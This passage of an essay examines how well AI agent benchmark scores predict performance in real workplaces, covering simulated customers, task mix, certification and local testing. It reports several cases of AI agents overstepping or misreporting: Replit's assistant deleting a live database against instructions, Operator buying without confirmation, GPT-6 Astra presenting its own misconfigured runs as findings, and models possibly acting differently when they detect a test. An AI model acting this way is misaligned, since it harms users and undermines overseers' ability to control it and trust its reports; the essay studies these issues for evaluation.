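The participants in that study were mostly white, and nearly nine in ten spoke English as their main language. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked whether simulated users represent some groups better than others. They recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, aiming for about 40 in each group, and gave each participant four of 18 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent.

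Before involving any people, the researchers changed only the model that played the customer and ran all 115 retail tasks three times with each. GPT-4o's success rate as the agent was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a difference of nine points that would usually count as progress if it were between two agents.

In the main experiment, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, although the older AAVE group had only 22 members.

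The researchers could recruit only younger adults in the other three countries, so the table compares participants aged 18 to 34.

| Participants aged 18–34 | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| US, AAVE | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |

The differences between countries could be due to chance. With simulated customers, the agent succeeded on 50% of the 18 tasks, almost exactly its rate with Standard American English speakers of all ages. A company relying on that figure would have overestimated the agent's success rate with another group of customers by more than ten points.

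The study cannot show that dialect itself caused the gap. All the Standard American English speakers were white and all the AAVE speakers were Black, so other differences between the groups could have contributed. But the agent made mistakes in the details of its actions in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers and 25.2% of those with Standard American English speakers, which fits the idea that it misunderstood AAVE speakers more often.

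Seshadri and colleagues also report that the agent succeeded less often with simulated users than with real ones on the hardest tasks, but more often on moderately difficult ones. On tasks it never completed with simulated users, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with American users. On tasks it completed 60% of the time with simulated users, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with American users.

Part of this pattern probably comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. They ran each task five times with a simulated user and picked three that the agent had failed all five times, three where it had succeeded once, and so on. An agent can fail a task five times in a row partly through bad luck, so it would probably do somewhat better on those tasks in a second round even with the same simulator, and it would tend to do worse on the tasks with the best records. This effect doesn't easily explain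 the 21-point drop at the 60% level, but with only three tasks at each level, one unusual task can change the result a lot.

Changing the simulated user's prompt made it match some groups better and others worse. Telling it to be less polite improved its calibration for AAVE speakers and for Indian and Kenyan participants but worsened it for speakers of Standard American English. Giving it an Indian name and a home in Mumbai brought it closer to Indian participants, but giving it a Kenyan name and a home in Nairobi moved it further from Kenyan participants.

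### Whether role-players behave like customers

The people in both studies were pretending to be customers. They had no flight to catch or money at stake, and their goals came from a sheet of instructions. This could have made them more patient than real customers, or more careless.

Carelessness may explain part of the gap between people and simulators. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and judged who was at fault in each.

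| Source of the failure | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

If a participant misreads the instructions and exchanges the wrong lamp, the task counts as a failure because the script specifies a different one. A real customer has no script and usually asks for the lamp they want. Participants also make mistakes that real customers would make, such as giving an old email address or forgetting half of a request, and a good agent should catch some of them. The published figures don't separate these mistakes from misreadings of the script, so the 63.6% success rate with people may be lower than the same agent would achieve with real customers who had the same problems.

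Zhou and colleagues tried to limit this problem by using GPT-5 to identify conversations with poor role-playing, which they discarded. Screening may also have removed some realistic confusion. In a test on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that a researcher considered good.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) avoids role-playing by using 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. Chen gave a simulator the start of a real conversation and had it write the customer's next message. Another language model then classified the real and simulated messages by how close the customer seemed to buying.

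The simulator was nearly right about people who went on to pay but much less accurate about those who did not. Real messages from people who did not pay showed resistance 25.1% of the time and deliberation 21.9%, while the simulated ones showed resistance 13.5% of the time and deliberation 40.1%. In one case, the real person said they were busy and stopped replying, while the simulated one asked about the price. Telling the simulator that it could lose interest made the simulated people less keen on average, but mostly by making the eventual buyers too reluctant.

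Service customers sometimes give up before their problem is solved, though someone who wants a refund has more reason to stay than a sales prospect does. τ-bench's simulated user normally ends the conversation only when its goal is met, so an agent that takes twenty messages to process a return can pass even if real customers would have left after ten.

### Simulated customers with tempers

*τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) gives each simulated customer one of 22 emotions, from annoyance and dread to relief and pride, along with a level of politeness, urgency and trust. Its 580 tasks cover ten settings, including an airline, a school and a telehealth service. The emotion does not change the facts of the task or the correct result. If the agent keeps asking unnecessary questions, the customer can end the conversation unsatisfied, and the agent fails.

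The researchers ran every task three times with each of two models as the customer.

| Model playing the customer | Best agent | Average success | Success in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 55.9% | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | 78.6% | 66.5% |

GLM-5.3 averaged 51.9% with the first simulated customer, so changing the customer raised its score by almost 27 points. That is far more than the difference between most of the leading agents. Any conclusion about how well agents handle upset customers therefore depends heavily on which simulator plays the customer.

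The low scores alone do not show that customers' emotions cause agents to fail, because the tasks are also longer than τ-bench's, requiring an average of 6.5 tool calls compared with three. Singh and colleagues found that the agents' most common fault was misunderstanding the request, followed by doing things in the wrong order and giving tools the wrong details. Ignoring the customer's feelings made up less than 2% of faults in every setting. Sympathetic replies tended to come with more follow-up questions and did not consistently improve success.

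Singh and colleagues report that the simulated customers invented facts in only 1.1% of failed runs. This is much lower than the error rates Barres's annotators found by hand, but it covers a narrower kind of error, and the model that judged the conversations is from the same Qwen3-235B family as one of the simulated customers. The check also cannot show whether an "exasperated" simulated customer behaves like an exasperated person. For now, the benchmark is better evidence that a customer's manner affects agents than of how often agents would fail with real angry callers.

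### The case for keeping simulators

Simulated customers are cheap and always available. Jain and Sandhu paid less than two cents per conversation for one of their more faithful simulators. Participants in the four-country study needed 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks, and a developer who changes an agent's prompt every day can't recruit 451 people to test each change. Simulators also let two laboratories test their agents with the same customers, which is hard to arrange with people.

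Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend using both simulators and people. Developers would use simulators to compare many agents on many tasks, then repeat a smaller set of tasks with people, covering every type of work and a range of difficulty. They would report whether the ranking of agents stayed the same.

This plan assumes that a simulator's bias affects all agents about equally, so that the better agent still comes first. Some results support this. In *CoworkerBench*, the same agent led whichever model played the colleagues, and in τ-Emotion-Bench, the same four agents came top with both simulated customers, though in a different order. But these results only compare simulators with each other. Each of the two human studies used a single agent (GPT-5.2 in one, GPT-4o in the other), so neither could test whether agents would rank the same way with real people.

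Tests with simulated customers may miss differences between agents that matter with real ones. Suppose one agent always asks for the order number and another often forgets. If the simulated customer gives the number in the first message, both agents find the order and pass. But the second agent will often fail with a real customer who types only "need to return something".

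## Whether a score carries over to another workplace

Even if simulated customers behaved exactly like real ones, an airline reading an agent's τ-bench score would be learning about a different airline, with its own booking system, rules and requests. The case against relying on that score when deciding whether to deploy an agent has four premises:

1. A decision to deploy concerns a particular system (a model with its scaffold, tools and permissions) and particular work.
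2. A benchmark tests a different system on different work.
3. Such differences can change how often an agent succeeds by enough to change the decision.
4. The score does not tell an organisation how large the change will be there.

If all four are true, a benchmark score cannot replace a test in the organisation itself. A manager with 20 agents to choose from could still use public scores to decide which three to try.

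### What a company puts to work

Whether a model is good enough for a workplace depends on what it will be allowed to do there. One shop might have an agent draft each refund for an employee to approve, while another lets the agent send the money. Even if both use the same model with the same error rate, only the first shop has a chance to catch a wrong refund before the customer receives it. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent with more autonomy needs to be more reliable. In their example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

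Benchmarks also leave out much of what surrounds a task at work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, compares three benchmarks of professional work. In all three, the agent gets one written request and hands in one result, so nobody clarifies the goal or sends back comments. The tasks are also separate from any company's general policies, processes and strategy. The designers removed confidential and personal information from the files, which may have made the data simpler.

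Whether such differences matter depends on how much an agent's success changes from one workplace to another. A driving test covers one route, but the licence is valid on other roads because driving skill carries over well from street to street.

### The same agent with a different mix of requests

Suppose an agent completes 95% of simple requests, such as cancelling one order, and 60% of compound ones, such as cancelling one order, exchanging an item from another and correcting an address. Its overall success rate is

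(share of simple requests × 95%) + (share of compound requests × 60%)

The agent would score 88% on a benchmark where 80% of requests are simple. At a company where only 30% of requests are simple, it would succeed 70.5% of the time. Out of 1,000 customers, it would fail 120 with the first mix and 295 with the second.

The mix can also change which agent is better. Imagine a second agent that completes 90% of simple requests and 75% of compound ones.

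| Mix of requests | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| 80% simple, 20% compound | 88% | 87% |
| 30% simple, 70% compound | 70.5% | 79.5% |

A company with mostly compound requests that chose the benchmark's winner would get the worse agent by nine points.

Gaps this large between types of work are common in real results. Gemini 2.5 Pro has one between software and administrative tasks in TheAgentCompany, and Kolibri-1 has one between telecom and banking tasks in the τ-bench family.

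A company can adjust a score for its own mix of requests by sorting last month's requests into types and putting each type's share into the formula. The benchmark must report results by type and have enough tasks of each type to give a usable estimate. If the company has those results but hasn't counted its requests, it can conclude only that the first agent's success rate would be between 60% and 95%.

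### What counting requests cannot correct

The formula assumes that an agent that completed 95% of the benchmark's simple requests will also complete 95% of the company's. Ordinary features of a workplace can make this assumption false.

Some workplace rules are unwritten. Staff at a shop may know that one large customer never pays for collection of returned goods, although the written policy charges everyone. An agent that follows the policy will bill that customer. When Yao and colleagues deleted τ-bench's written airline policy, GPT-4o's score fell by about two-thirds, which gives some idea of how much worse an agent might do when it can't see the rules. Most companies write down at least some of their rules, so the drop should usually be smaller. Conversely, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) found that models did better work on *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks,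 when given more context.

Real records are often messy. A customer may have two accounts, one under a former name, so cancelling an order means first searching both accounts for it. APEX-Agents, the benchmark of banking, consulting and legal work, imitates this by including duplicate files and half-finished projects unrelated to the task. Brand and Burnham think this probably makes it a better test of how an agent copes with unfamiliar surroundings, but they can't say how realistic the mess is.

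An old booking system may have no tools an agent can call, or may accept a change on screen and apply it only overnight. Most agents coped with renamed fields in Princeton's robustness tests, but those tests did not include changes this large.

Policies and software also change after the test. If a shop shortens its refund period from 30 days to 14 on Monday but doesn't update its help page until Thursday, an agent that reads the page will give the wrong answer for three days. Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests over time because companies move databases, change data formats and update tools. Benchmarks go out of date too. About 5% of GDPval's tasks assume a date that has now passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and an agent can now look up what happened.

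If these problems cut the agent's success rate on simple requests from 95% to 80%, its overall rate with the benchmark's 80/20 mix would drop from 88% to 76%. A company can't learn the lower success rate on simple requests from the benchmark, however carefully it counts its requests. The formula also doesn't correct for differences between simulated and real customers.

A model might also behave differently when it identifies a setting as a test. τ-bench's policies and tasks are public, so a model could have seen them in training and recognise them later. If it followed rules more carefully on the benchmark than on a live service desk, its score would overstate how well it follows them in real use.

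### Two benchmarks built from professional work

Benchmarks can narrow the gap by getting their tasks from professionals. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index (RLI) both do this and compare an agent's work with a professional's.

For GDPval, OpenAI chose the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output, then 44 well-paid, mostly computer-based occupations within them. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a quote from a spreadsheet of prices. According to Epoch AI, an expert ranks two deliverables without knowing which came from the model and which from a person.

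The RLI uses projects that clients had already paid for. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected them from freelancers on the website Upwork for *Remote Labor Index*, a collaboration between the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* page, the researchers started with 550 projects from 358 freelancers and kept 240. For each project, evaluators compare the agent's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that meet this standard.

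| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320 | 240 |
| Origin | Written by experienced professionals | Finished freelance projects |
| Usual output | Documents, spreadsheets, presentations | Video, 3D models, designs, audio |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Best result, February 2026 | 74% at least as good as the professional | 4% at least as good as the professional |

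GPT-5.2 matched or beat the professional in 71% of GDPval comparisons at its highest effort setting, but its automation rate on the RLI was only 2.5% at medium effort. The two tests differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to a single cause. Brand and Burnham point to the RLI's longer projects and to models' weakness with images, video and sound. A video studio that judged GPT-5.2 by its GDPval result would have greatly overestimated it, even though experts wrote GDPval's tasks and graded the work.

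Both benchmarks also leave out a lot of work. The RLI covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes projects that need direct contact with the client, such as customer service and tutoring, so it offers no direct evidence about the kind of work τ-bench simulates. GDPval's best official result in February was 60% wins, 14% ties and 26% losses. A company would need to know whether a loss meant slightly weaker formatting or a serious error in a quote.

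Scale Labs reports that evaluators agreed on 94.4% of automation-rate judgements. Such high agreement was easy to achieve when almost all the work failed. Two evaluators who each rejected 97.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The agreement rate will be more informative now that agents pass a larger share of projects.

### How quickly the results changed

Agents have improved a great deal on the RLI since it came out. The first three results below come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the last from *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for that model.

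| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The argument that agents can't do real freelance work because they fail 97% of it is therefore badly out of date. But even a capable agent's score may not carry over to another workplace if the agent's success varies between settings in ways the score doesn't reveal.

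The test set-up changed along with the models. In the first tests, agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July 2026, they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and, where a project needed one, a powerful graphics processor. The budget rose from $30 per project to $50, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety also added a second agent that reviews each deliverable as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. Part of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% may come from these changes. A design firm that gives Fable 5 one hour and no reviewer is using a different system from the one that scored 15.8%.

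The researchers also looked for a simple way to predict which projects an agent would complete. Some evaluators measure an agent's ability by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete reliably. This works if tasks that take people longer are also harder for agents, as is often true in programming. In the RLI, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as human working time increased. Agents failed some jobs that are quick for people, such as writing out the notes of a piece of music, and finished in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. A company therefore can't assume that an agent will do better on its short projects than on the RLI's long ones.

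### An organisation that tested agents on its own work

Early in 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, gave agents several of his regular tasks, and the agents failed all of them. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* presents the exercise as a way to track progress in an actual job, to be repeated as agents improve.

The organisation then expanded the test, giving six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every result if an employee had submitted it.

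The failures were often in judgement. GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on several AI models. It set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The report would have looked complete to a grader that checked only whether the agent had run the experiment and described the results. In another task, Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a chart with too much information.

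But Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates the step. The 65% average therefore leaves out the task that an agent did best. In the same office, the same model was not good enough to make a designed chart. Epoch could hardly have predicted this difference from general measures of ability.

New models did not change the overall result. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two models and four others in November. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, although two of the six led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

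Eleven tasks are too few to estimate how much of Epoch's work agents could do, and other organisations might accept work that Epoch would send back. But Epoch's own standard is the right one for decisions about work at Epoch.

### Failures after deployment

Rabanser and colleagues cite three incidents from press reports. An AI assistant made by the programming company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A New York City chatbot gave businesses advice that would have led them to break the law. The researchers say each system had been judged capable in internal assessments.

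These incidents prove that such failures can happen, but not how often. Reporters write about an assistant deleting a database, but not about the days when the same assistant caused no such damage, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from their reports. The incidents also don't show that a high benchmark score led anyone to deploy these systems.

The Replit and Operator incidents show why a description of what a company deploys should include the agent's permissions. τ-bench's tools change one customer's records at a time, and none of them can delete the database. An agent could therefore earn a perfect score without being tested on whether it would delete a database, as Replit's agent did. The Operator case is closer to τ-bench because the agent skipped a confirmation, which τ-bench's reward does not check.

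### When scores on different benchmarks agree

Defenders of benchmarks can reply that an agent's score on one test strongly predicts its score on another. If results are consistent across programming, office work and science, they should also be consistent with results at a particular company. Anthropic's figures partly support this argument.

| Benchmark | Fable 5.2 | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
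|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 41.3% | 17.9% | 21.3% | 20.8% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4% | 31.4% | 42.5% | 41.4% |
| OSWorld 2.1 (computer use) | 89.3% | 83.5% | 87.2% | 79.5% |
| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 69.9% | 56.3% | 62.3% | 65.5% |
| AA-Briefcase (knowledge work, marked against a list of requirements) | 66.1% | 61.5% | 61.2% | 52.0% |

Fable 5.2 comes first in every row, so a buyer who knew only one of these results would have picked the model that also led on the other benchmarks, though Anthropic chose which benchmarks to publish for its own product.

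The order below first place is less stable. GPT-6 Astra is second in programming and last in computer use and knowledge work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found a similar reversal using the Epoch Capabilities Index, where GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 166 to 164 overall but trailed it 164 to 167 on programming. Agreement between benchmarks looks strongest when the models range from very weak to very strong, because the weak ones do badly everywhere. A company usually chooses among a few of the strongest models, where the differences are small and depend more on the kind of work.

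Sometimes even the leading model changes from one benchmark to another. On Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, which ranks models by comparing their work on GDPval tasks head to head, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points and Fable 5.2 is sixth with 1830. That is close to a tie, since their margins of error overlap. On the RLI, Fable 5.2 completes almost twice as many projects as Opus 5.5. A company that produces documents would therefore have little reason to pay more for Fable 5.2, but a company that produces animations might have a very good reason to.

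A company also can't tell from a ranking how often an agent will succeed there. Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by two points on OSWorld and by 20 on the RLI, and nobody could have worked out the second gap from the first. The Center for AI Safety found the same problem when it built an AI judge to replace the RLI's human evaluators. The researchers adjusted the judge until it passed about 3% of the work of four older models, as the human evaluators had, and then used it on two newer models.

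| Model | Passed by people | Passed by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. But it overstated the newer models' success two- to threefold, perhaps partly because some work only looked finished. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but an evaluator had to open the 3D file to see that the 3D model was untextured and misshapen. The Center for AI Safety concludes that such a judge can track relative progress but can't replace people for measuring absolute ability. A company needs to know an agent's absolute ability when deciding whether to let it work alone.

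Good evidence of how benchmark scores relate to workplace performance could weaken this reply. If researchers tested many agents at many companies and found that success rates there were always about ten points below scores on a certain benchmark, the next company could subtract ten points from an agent's score and have a reasonable forecast. No public study appears to have done this for TheAgentCompany or τ-bench. Such a study would require local tests at many companies, and later companies would have to resemble those companies for the forecast to hold.

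### When stronger models improve almost everywhere

A related objection is that progress in AI is broad. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to evaluate AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks derived from the O*NET database. Across more than 60,000 evaluations, models mostly improved continuously and on a wide range of tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps confined to a few areas. If progress is that broad, a company can expect a model with higher public scores to do better on the company's own work too.

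This is a good reason to expect improvement, at least on written tasks of the kind the workers evaluated, but it doesn't show that the improved agent will be good enough. Suppose a new model raises success from 70% to 85% at every service desk. A shop that checks each refund may accept 85%, while an airline that needs 98% still can't let the agent work alone. To judge this, each workplace must know its own starting success rate as well as the size of the gain.

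The objection becomes stronger as agents approach perfection. An agent that completes 99% of both simple and compound requests will have a 99% success rate with any mix of the two, so the task-mix example no longer applies. Unwritten rules remain a problem because even a very capable agent cannot follow a rule it has no way of knowing. It might notice that something is missing and ask, but only if the company has given it someone to ask.

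### Rebuilding a benchmark around a company's own rules

The most practical objection is that a company can adapt a published benchmark. An airline could keep τ-bench's design but replace the invented policy with its own, add copies of its own tools and write tasks based on last month's calls. The resulting score would then reflect performance on that airline's work.

Zapier, a company that connects business applications, first built AutomationBench for internal use, to help choose which models to deploy. *Introducing AutomationBench* explains that existing benchmarks did not measure whether a model could do the work the company cared about. Zapier had unusually good material to draw on, because its platform runs more than 2 billion AI tasks a month.

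A company that replaces parts of a benchmark with its own material is running a local evaluation, which on this argument is what it needs, even if the test is still called a benchmark. The quality of the evidence depends on how much the company replaces. An airline that inserts its own policy but keeps τ-bench's tidy database and patient customers has tested whether the agent can apply the airline's rules, but not how it will cope with the airline's records and callers.

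AutomationBench's role also changed when Zapier released it. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Fable 5.2 on it by 53.9% to 51.4%. That result is relevant to Zapier when it chooses between models for work it knows well, but a hospital's billing office reading the same scores would again be looking at a test of someone else's work.

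## What certification would require and what an organisation can test itself

A shop that rebuilds τ-bench around its own policy and customers gets a result about its own work, but it still has to decide what it can promise based on that result. *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes claim validation, which checks whether a system performs as claimed within stated limitations. That question is easier to answer with a yes or no, and US consumer-protection law often provides remedies when a company's claim is false. A certificate is a claim of this kind, so it has to be specific enough for someone to show that it is wrong.

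### What a certificate has to name

Suppose an online shop gets 10,000 service requests a month and wants an agent to handle returns and refunds. The table shows what a certificate for that agent might contain and how much of it a τ-bench or TheAgentCompany score could supply.

| Item | A certificate for the shop's agent | What a benchmark score supplies |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | A dated model release with the shop's prompt, tools and permissions | The model and scaffold that the evaluators ran |
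| Conditions of use | Returns and refunds by chat, in English, under the March policy | An invented business with simulated people |
| Requirement | The right customer agrees to and receives the right refund | τ-bench: the correct database and figures. TheAgentCompany: every checkpoint passed |
| Tolerated failures | Minor errors on 2% of requests, and a wrong refund above $200 on one in 10,000 | No pass mark and no limit on severity |
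| Evidence | Test cases, transcripts, grading decisions and margins of error | Public tasks and graders, sometimes with transcripts |
| Who answers for it | The head of customer service | Nobody, as far as the shop's customers are concerned |
| When it lapses | After six months, or at any change of model, prompt, tool or policy | No date |

Of the requirements for certification, a benchmark score best meets the one for evidence. Anyone can download the tasks and graders and repeat the test, and a verified entry on Sierra's leaderboard includes complete transcripts. A good report also identifies the exact system tested, although the shop would run the same model with different tools.

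The most important gap is that nobody has set a tolerated failure rate. GPT-5 completed 81% of τ²-bench's retail tasks, but nobody has determined whether that is enough for a shop or how much damage the other 19% would do. The answer depends on what each kind of failure costs. If a shop handles 10,000 requests a month and the agent makes a minor error on 2% of them, at $5 of staff time per fix, the 200 errors cost $1,000 a month. If the same number of errors were large refunds made by mistake, at $500 each, they would cost $100,000. A certificate would therefore need a separate limit for each kind of failure.

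A certificate also has to lapse when the system or the work changes, because it is about what the system will do next. Benchmark scores don't lapse, because they record past results. TheAgentCompany's 24.0% from December 2024 is still a correct record of what one agent did that month.

Aviation shows how demanding certification can be. Rabanser and colleagues report that the US aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, requires flight-critical software to run deterministically, and has manufacturers test sensors in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer could show that it meets the target by flying one aircraft and counting failures. Engineers have to combine tests with backup systems and an analysis of how each part can fail. A language model is much harder to analyse this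 way, because the same request can lead to different actions and nobody can list every mistake it might make. Engineers can still analyse the ordinary software around it, such as a payment tool that rejects refunds above a fixed sum. Aviation also keeps collecting evidence after certification. Princeton University's comment to NIST credits anonymous incident reports with enormous gains in safety and recommends structured reporting for AI too.

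### Voluntary guidance and binding law

NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) is the central part of the AI Risk Management Framework, a general, voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI. It recommends testing a system before deployment and regularly afterwards, and demonstrating its performance "for conditions similar to deployment setting(s)". It also recommends that an organisation decide how much risk it will tolerate, record the risks it has not measured, involve assessors who did not build the system, and have senior leaders take responsibility for the decisions. These recommendations cover most of the items in the table, but the organisation has to supply the numbers. NIST is revising the framework.

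The framework has an online companion, which is also voluntary. Its chapter on measurement, NIST's *Measure*, predicts that "local evaluations will be necessary" because current AI systems depend on the context in which they were developed and transfer poorly to others. It advises organisations to record how the test setting differs from the deployment, and to look for groups of requests with serious failures that an average would hide. At the shop, one such group might be requests from customers with two accounts. If these customers make 2% of requests and the agent fails half of them, the overall success rate drops by only one percentage point.

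In *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI*, Smith (2026) reports that NIST's January 2026 draft guidance describes automated benchmarks as working best on tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable, and less well where the work is subjective, changes over time or involves people. At a refund desk, a benchmark is suited to checking that a refund matches the price of a returned lamp, but not to judging whether the agent handled a confused customer well. The draft also tells evaluators to qualify their claims and not to generalise a result beyond its intended scope.

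In August 2026, NIST published a draft method for organisations that want to design their own tests, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. An organisation starts from its own objectives and works through four stages to a set of test events, each producing data on something it wants to measure. The method covers agents as well as other kinds of AI. International guidance on agents is less developed. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement, published best practices for automated evaluation but excluded agent evaluations, explaining that agents raise extra questions about reliability, scaffold design and sandbox set-up. The document also does not cover how to build an evaluation or interpret its results, the two things the shop most needs to know.

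The EU's AI Act, by contrast, legally requires companies to test high-risk AI systems before selling them, against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance to suit the system's intended purpose. These duties were postponed in 2026 and now begin on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. They would probably cover an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that refunds lamps, so the shop's own tests would remain voluntary even in Europe.

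### Testing an agent on past cases

The shop's local evaluation begins with a random sample of real requests, perhaps 300 from the last three months, so that common and rare requests appear in their usual proportions. The shop can add cases of the most expensive kinds if it reports them separately, because only the random sample estimates the overall success rate. The people who write the agent's prompt should not see all the cases, or they may tune the prompt to the test.

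Next, the shop writes down the rules its staff actually follow, including habits that aren't in the official policy, such as free collection for one large customer. This often helps before the agent runs, because two employees may discover that they have been treating the same request differently.

Two staff members should then decide the correct outcome of each case separately, without seeing the agent's answer, and a supervisor can settle their disagreements. If a refund and a replacement are both acceptable, the grader has to accept either. These steps protect outcome validity, as described earlier.

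Zhu and colleagues designed their checklist for public benchmarks, but much of it applies here too. A program that carries out the known correct solution should pass every case. The agent must not have access to the answers, and no case may leave anything in the system that could affect the next. The shop should also run an agent that does nothing and see how many cases it passes. When the researchers applied the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, they cut its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

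The agent can now attempt the cases on a copy of the shop's records. If it asks a question that the employee in the original conversation never asked, the transcript contains no reply, so a colleague or a simulated customer has to answer. Simulated customers have the limitations described earlier. The shop can also show the agent live requests and record what it would do while employees continue to serve the customers. This tests the agent's decisions on current cases, but not its conversations.

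### Releasing it a little at a time

If the agent does well enough, the shop can let it handle 5% of requests, or 500 a month. Software should choose these at random, since staff may send the agent the easy ones. Random assignment also lets the shop compare the agent with its employees on the same mix of work. Rabanser and colleagues suggest minimum thresholds for consistency and safety that an agent must meet before it moves from a pilot to full production. The shop should set its thresholds before it sees the results.

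Employees then review a sample of the agent's conversations and watch for complaints, reversed payments and other signs of trouble. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) explains that even careful testing before release is not enough, because controlled tests cannot reproduce all the ways people use a system and some models have detected that they were being evaluated. The NIST report draws on workshops with about 200 outside experts and officials from more than ten federal agencies. Participants repeatedly asked for more guidance on monitoring methods, which suggests that a shop will not find an established procedure.

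The agent needs retesting after any change to its model, prompt, tools or policy. The shop can rerun its old cases to see whether the agent now fails any it used to pass, and add recent cases so that the tests reflect current work. If the refund period has changed, staff must also update the expected answers in the old cases, or the agent will fail for following the new rule.

### What teams with working agents do

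Few teams seem to take all these steps. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams whose agents were in use or in a pilot. Fifteen had no set of test cases with expected results. They relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the outcomes. Of the other five, four built their test set from material they already had, such as logs and support tickets, and one wrote its test set from scratch with expert answers.

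People do most of the checking. The survey question on evaluation methods had 31 answers, and respondents could choose more than one method.

| How teams check their agents | Share of 31 answers |
|---|---|
| People review the output | 74% |
| A language model judges it | 52% |
| Fixed rules check it | 42% |

Every interviewed team that used a language model as a judge also used human reviewers. In two cases, the judge gave each response a confidence score, and experts reviewed the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The random sample reveals cases where the judge was confident but wrong.

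Teams also limited what their agents could do. About two-thirds of the agents in the survey took no more than ten steps before a person intervened, and 52% served the organisation's own employees, who can spot errors more easily than outside customers. One team's agent investigates software faults but can only read the live systems, so it writes a report and an engineer decides what to change. Other teams let agents make changes in a sandbox and run automatic checks before anything reaches the live system.

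Pan and colleagues studied teams that got an agent into use and did not compare them with teams that failed, so the study cannot show which practices prevent failures. Many participants came from the researchers' own professional networks, and the data end in November 2025, before the large improvements in agents during 2026. The researchers advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The study is still good evidence that experienced teams often deploy agents without a formal test set and compensate with human review and tight permissions.

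### What 300 clean tests leave open

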